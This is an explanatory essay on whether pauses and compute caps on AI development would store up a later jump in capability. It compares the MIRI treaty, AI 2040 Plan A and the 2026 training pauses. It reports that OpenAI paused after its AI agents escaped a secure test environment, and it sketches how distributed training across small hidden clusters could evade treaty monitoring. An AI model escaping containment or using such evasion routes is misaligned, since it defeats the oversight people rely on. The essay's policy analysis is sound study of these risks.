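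A pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into better AI, including chips, factories, research, software tools and new recruits. A sharp rise afterwards would be plausible if the pause held back only one of these, but with all of them behind schedule and many steps that have to happen in order, developers couldn't catch up at once. However fast the rebound, a three-year pause would also delay AGI by at least a year if it would otherwise have arrived in two.

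A commenter on the essay did the opposite calculation. Over a three-year pause, chips might become 64 times as good for the money, methods 64 times as efficient, and developers willing to spend 8 times as much on a run. Together, these would increase a run's effective compute about 32,000-fold.

The first factor is too high. The commenter assumed three new generations of Nvidia's gaming chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, but Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, so the gain would be 8-fold. With methods improving 3-fold a year, the total falls to about 1,700-fold, which would still be a very large increase.

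The two sides also disagree about who buys chips. The essay's author thinks Nvidia would cut back if its largest customers stopped training bigger models. The commenter replies that Nvidia also sells chips for games, and that people would want to keep running the AI they already had. The commenter has turned out to be largely right. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers, and the shortage of 2026 came mostly from people using AI agents. A cap on training runs would leave that demand in place but remove some of the rest, because investors are also paying for the better models they expect.

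Another commenter thinks the argument depends on what kind of pause governments choose. If they stopped all AI research, only hardware would improve much, and the essay would be right. But the commenter thinks the most anyone can hope for is a limit on the largest training runs, and expects about 90% of the overhang to remain with that limit in place. The limit might even attract research money, because the leading companies couldn't pull ahead by training larger models, so newcomers could catch up and compete on methods.

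### What each kind of limit freezes

Proposals differ in which of the inputs to AI they hold back, and so in what they allow to build up.

| What the limit freezes | What keeps growing | Most likely source of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | Chips and methods | The end of the cap, or a method efficient enough to fit under it |
| The supply of chips | Methods, more slowly | A much better method, on a smaller stock of chips |
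| Research on methods | Chips and training runs | A method that someone finds anyway |
| The largest runs and research | Chips | A secret project, or the collapse of the agreement |

The oldest of these ideas is a cap on training runs. Miotti (2023) drafted an agreement that would ban any AI system trained with more than an agreed amount of compute, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

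Freezing the supply of chips does the most to prevent an overhang. A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so a government that delayed one couldn't quickly undo the delay. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips for their experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, experiments are the only source of better algorithms. One reader of the *AI 2040* scenario thinks that heavy restrictions on chips, without limits on research, could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. The reader gives no calculation, and the estimate would be far too high if AI that could already do research kept improving its own software on existing chips.

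### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

The most detailed plan for freezing both training runs and research comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that might last for decades. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models.

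The cap weakens as training methods improve. The table shows how much training compute the methods in use at the start would need to match a 10^24 FLOP run that uses later methods.

| Years after the start | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^29 |
| 10 | 6 × 10^28 | 10^34 |

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A legal run could match Grok 4 after five years and eight months at the slower rate, or two years and eight months at the faster one. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep capability constant. After five years at the slower rate, the cap would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the treaty's monitoring threshold. At the faster rate it would be 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 30% of full speed could do in about nine hours.

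At that speed, sixteen H100s could do 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, an owner who ignored the rules could use them to train a model of Grok 4's level, with no inspector on site, after about seven years. At 10-fold a year, this would be possible after about three and a half years.

These calculations may exaggerate the erosion. The measured rates come from years when training compute was growing fast, and Forethought points out that gains would be smaller under a fixed cap if most of them depend on scale. In that case, a hard cap would work better than the treaty's designers expect, and they would have less reason to restrict research. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, as small-scale pre-training suggests, legal runs would not match Grok 4 for 15 years. But that rate leaves out gains from better data and post-training, which may now matter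 more. Developers under the cap could also distill models made before the treaty, which would help them match the old frontier.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances general AI, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden improvements as well as the steady 3-fold one. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress, and a similar advance could undermine the treaty with little warning. They also fear methods outside today's approach that might need far less compute. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

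The treaty would leave existing chips running, so a country that broke it could quickly start a large run. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep the benefits of current AI. After destroying the chips and the factories that make them, it might take a decade or more to rebuild enough for anyone to start such a run.

### Small clusters nobody watches

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who helped write the treaty, examines how such a regime could fail. One way is distributed training, in which developers split a single run across many places. A group could use dozens of small clusters, each below the limit, to do a run too large for any one of them. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled group might hide that traffic.

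Limits on training also have to work before anyone creates a dangerous model. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The leading downloadable models take up only about a terabyte each, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. So if one developer trains a model that can do AI research by itself, a limit on later training runs might do little to stop progress. Copies of the model could look for better methods on ordinary chips, and a ban on human research wouldn't apply to them.

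Barnett considers further algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can take back an idea. He expects governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. In the meantime, he recommends tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and renting out computing power through large data centres instead of selling chips to many small buyers. These measures would not slow AI today, but without them a later limit might be unenforceable.

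### Plan A: more compute, slower methods

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes nearly the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among its six authors. The scenario describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

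*A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describes an agreement between two countries that begins with a temporary halt to all new training runs. Both countries then put their chips in data centres that the other can inspect, and they jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability. Training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035, or about 4.6-fold a year. This is close to the recent trend, so nearly all the slowing has to come from methods rather than compute.

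This choice has to do with trust. Chips are large, expensive and countable, whereas ideas spread. Training is easier to inspect when it needs enormous data centres. If methods kept improving, a dangerous model might eventually need only a university department's hardware, and neither country could be sure that the other wasn't training one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* also argues that a total halt would not last, comparing it to arms control. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, after Russia and the United States had fallen out over Ukraine, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If a halt collapsed after decades, the AI race would start again.

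But Plan A could also store up a jump. Suppose someone in 2026 could have found a method that cut training compute 3-fold at 10^26 FLOP, but the restrictions delayed its discovery until 2035. If its advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, it would cut training compute well over 100-fold at 10^32 FLOP. Forethought adds that larger runs would make such a method easier to find, because even a clumsy version would clearly beat the approved methods. Raising compute while holding methods back would therefore undermine the plan if future gains depend on scale as past ones did.

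The plan's best protection is the ceiling on capability. Anyone who discovered a new method and obeyed the agreement could use it only to train an equally capable model with less compute. The danger comes from chips outside the agreement, which the authors estimate at about 1.5% of each side's stock. China owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so about 15,000 of its chips would have been outside the agreement. In a year those could do around 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than was used to train GPT-5. The authors expect a project using such chips to need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, but a method with such a large advantage could make that time much shorter.

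### The breakthrough in a small lab

Some critics think Plan A monitors the wrong people. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argues that researchers may well discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would not prevent this. The critic would make it a crime to publish advanced methods and restrict the field to researchers with a security clearance.

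Plan A does the reverse and requires companies to publish their research, in the hope that a company will invest less in finding better methods if it can't keep them to itself. The critic replies that researchers published most of the important ideas in AI, including the Transformer, without any such rule. In the discussion that followed, a co-author of the plan said that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had the method, each could run superintelligent AI without the other knowing.

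This disagreement depends on how much compute the unknown method would need. If about 90% of progress depends on scale, as another commenter believes, small labs are unlikely to produce the method, and rules for large clusters cover most of the risk.

Byrnes expects pauses and compute limits to cover very little. He doubts that existing efforts to delay AGI help much, because he thinks progress towards it comes from researchers experimenting with tiny models and publishing the results. The run he describes, a couple of weeks on ten or so H100s, would use about 4 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% of full speed on fewer than 16 chips, so even the MIRI treaty's compute limits would allow it without approval. Only the treaty's ban on research would stand in the way. A pause on large runs would not affect the kind of overhang Byrnes has in mind unless it pushed money and talent towards the new method sooner.

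### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies have stopped or delayed training for safety reasons. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after AI agents got out of a secure test environment. The company had already paused once, but the improvements it made afterwards proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

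Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and the security of the model's files, and that no incident prompted the decision.

Both pauses were too short to test the overhang argument. Training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, so effective compute rises about 8% in 11 days and 37% in six weeks. Even if progress caught up completely after either pause, the jump would be smaller than the usual step between one model and the next.

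The delays may also be much shorter than the pauses. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate is this short because research continued while the large run was paused, and research drives most of the progress in the model. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

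Amodei has proposed a different restriction, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the same project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent.

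A limit on research compute would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies disclose how they use their chips, let auditors check, and use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. The rest would go to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. But companies would still have the chips and could return them to research as soon as the rule lapsed. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable.

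All these rules limit what goes into AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limiting a result instead: perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI better. More efficient methods would erode a cap on FLOP but not this limit, because a developer would reach the same perplexity with less compute and still have to stop there. Developers could still accumulate chips and better methods while the limit was in place, though. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but consider it weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. The limit also doesn't cover improvements made after pre-training, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from developing o1.
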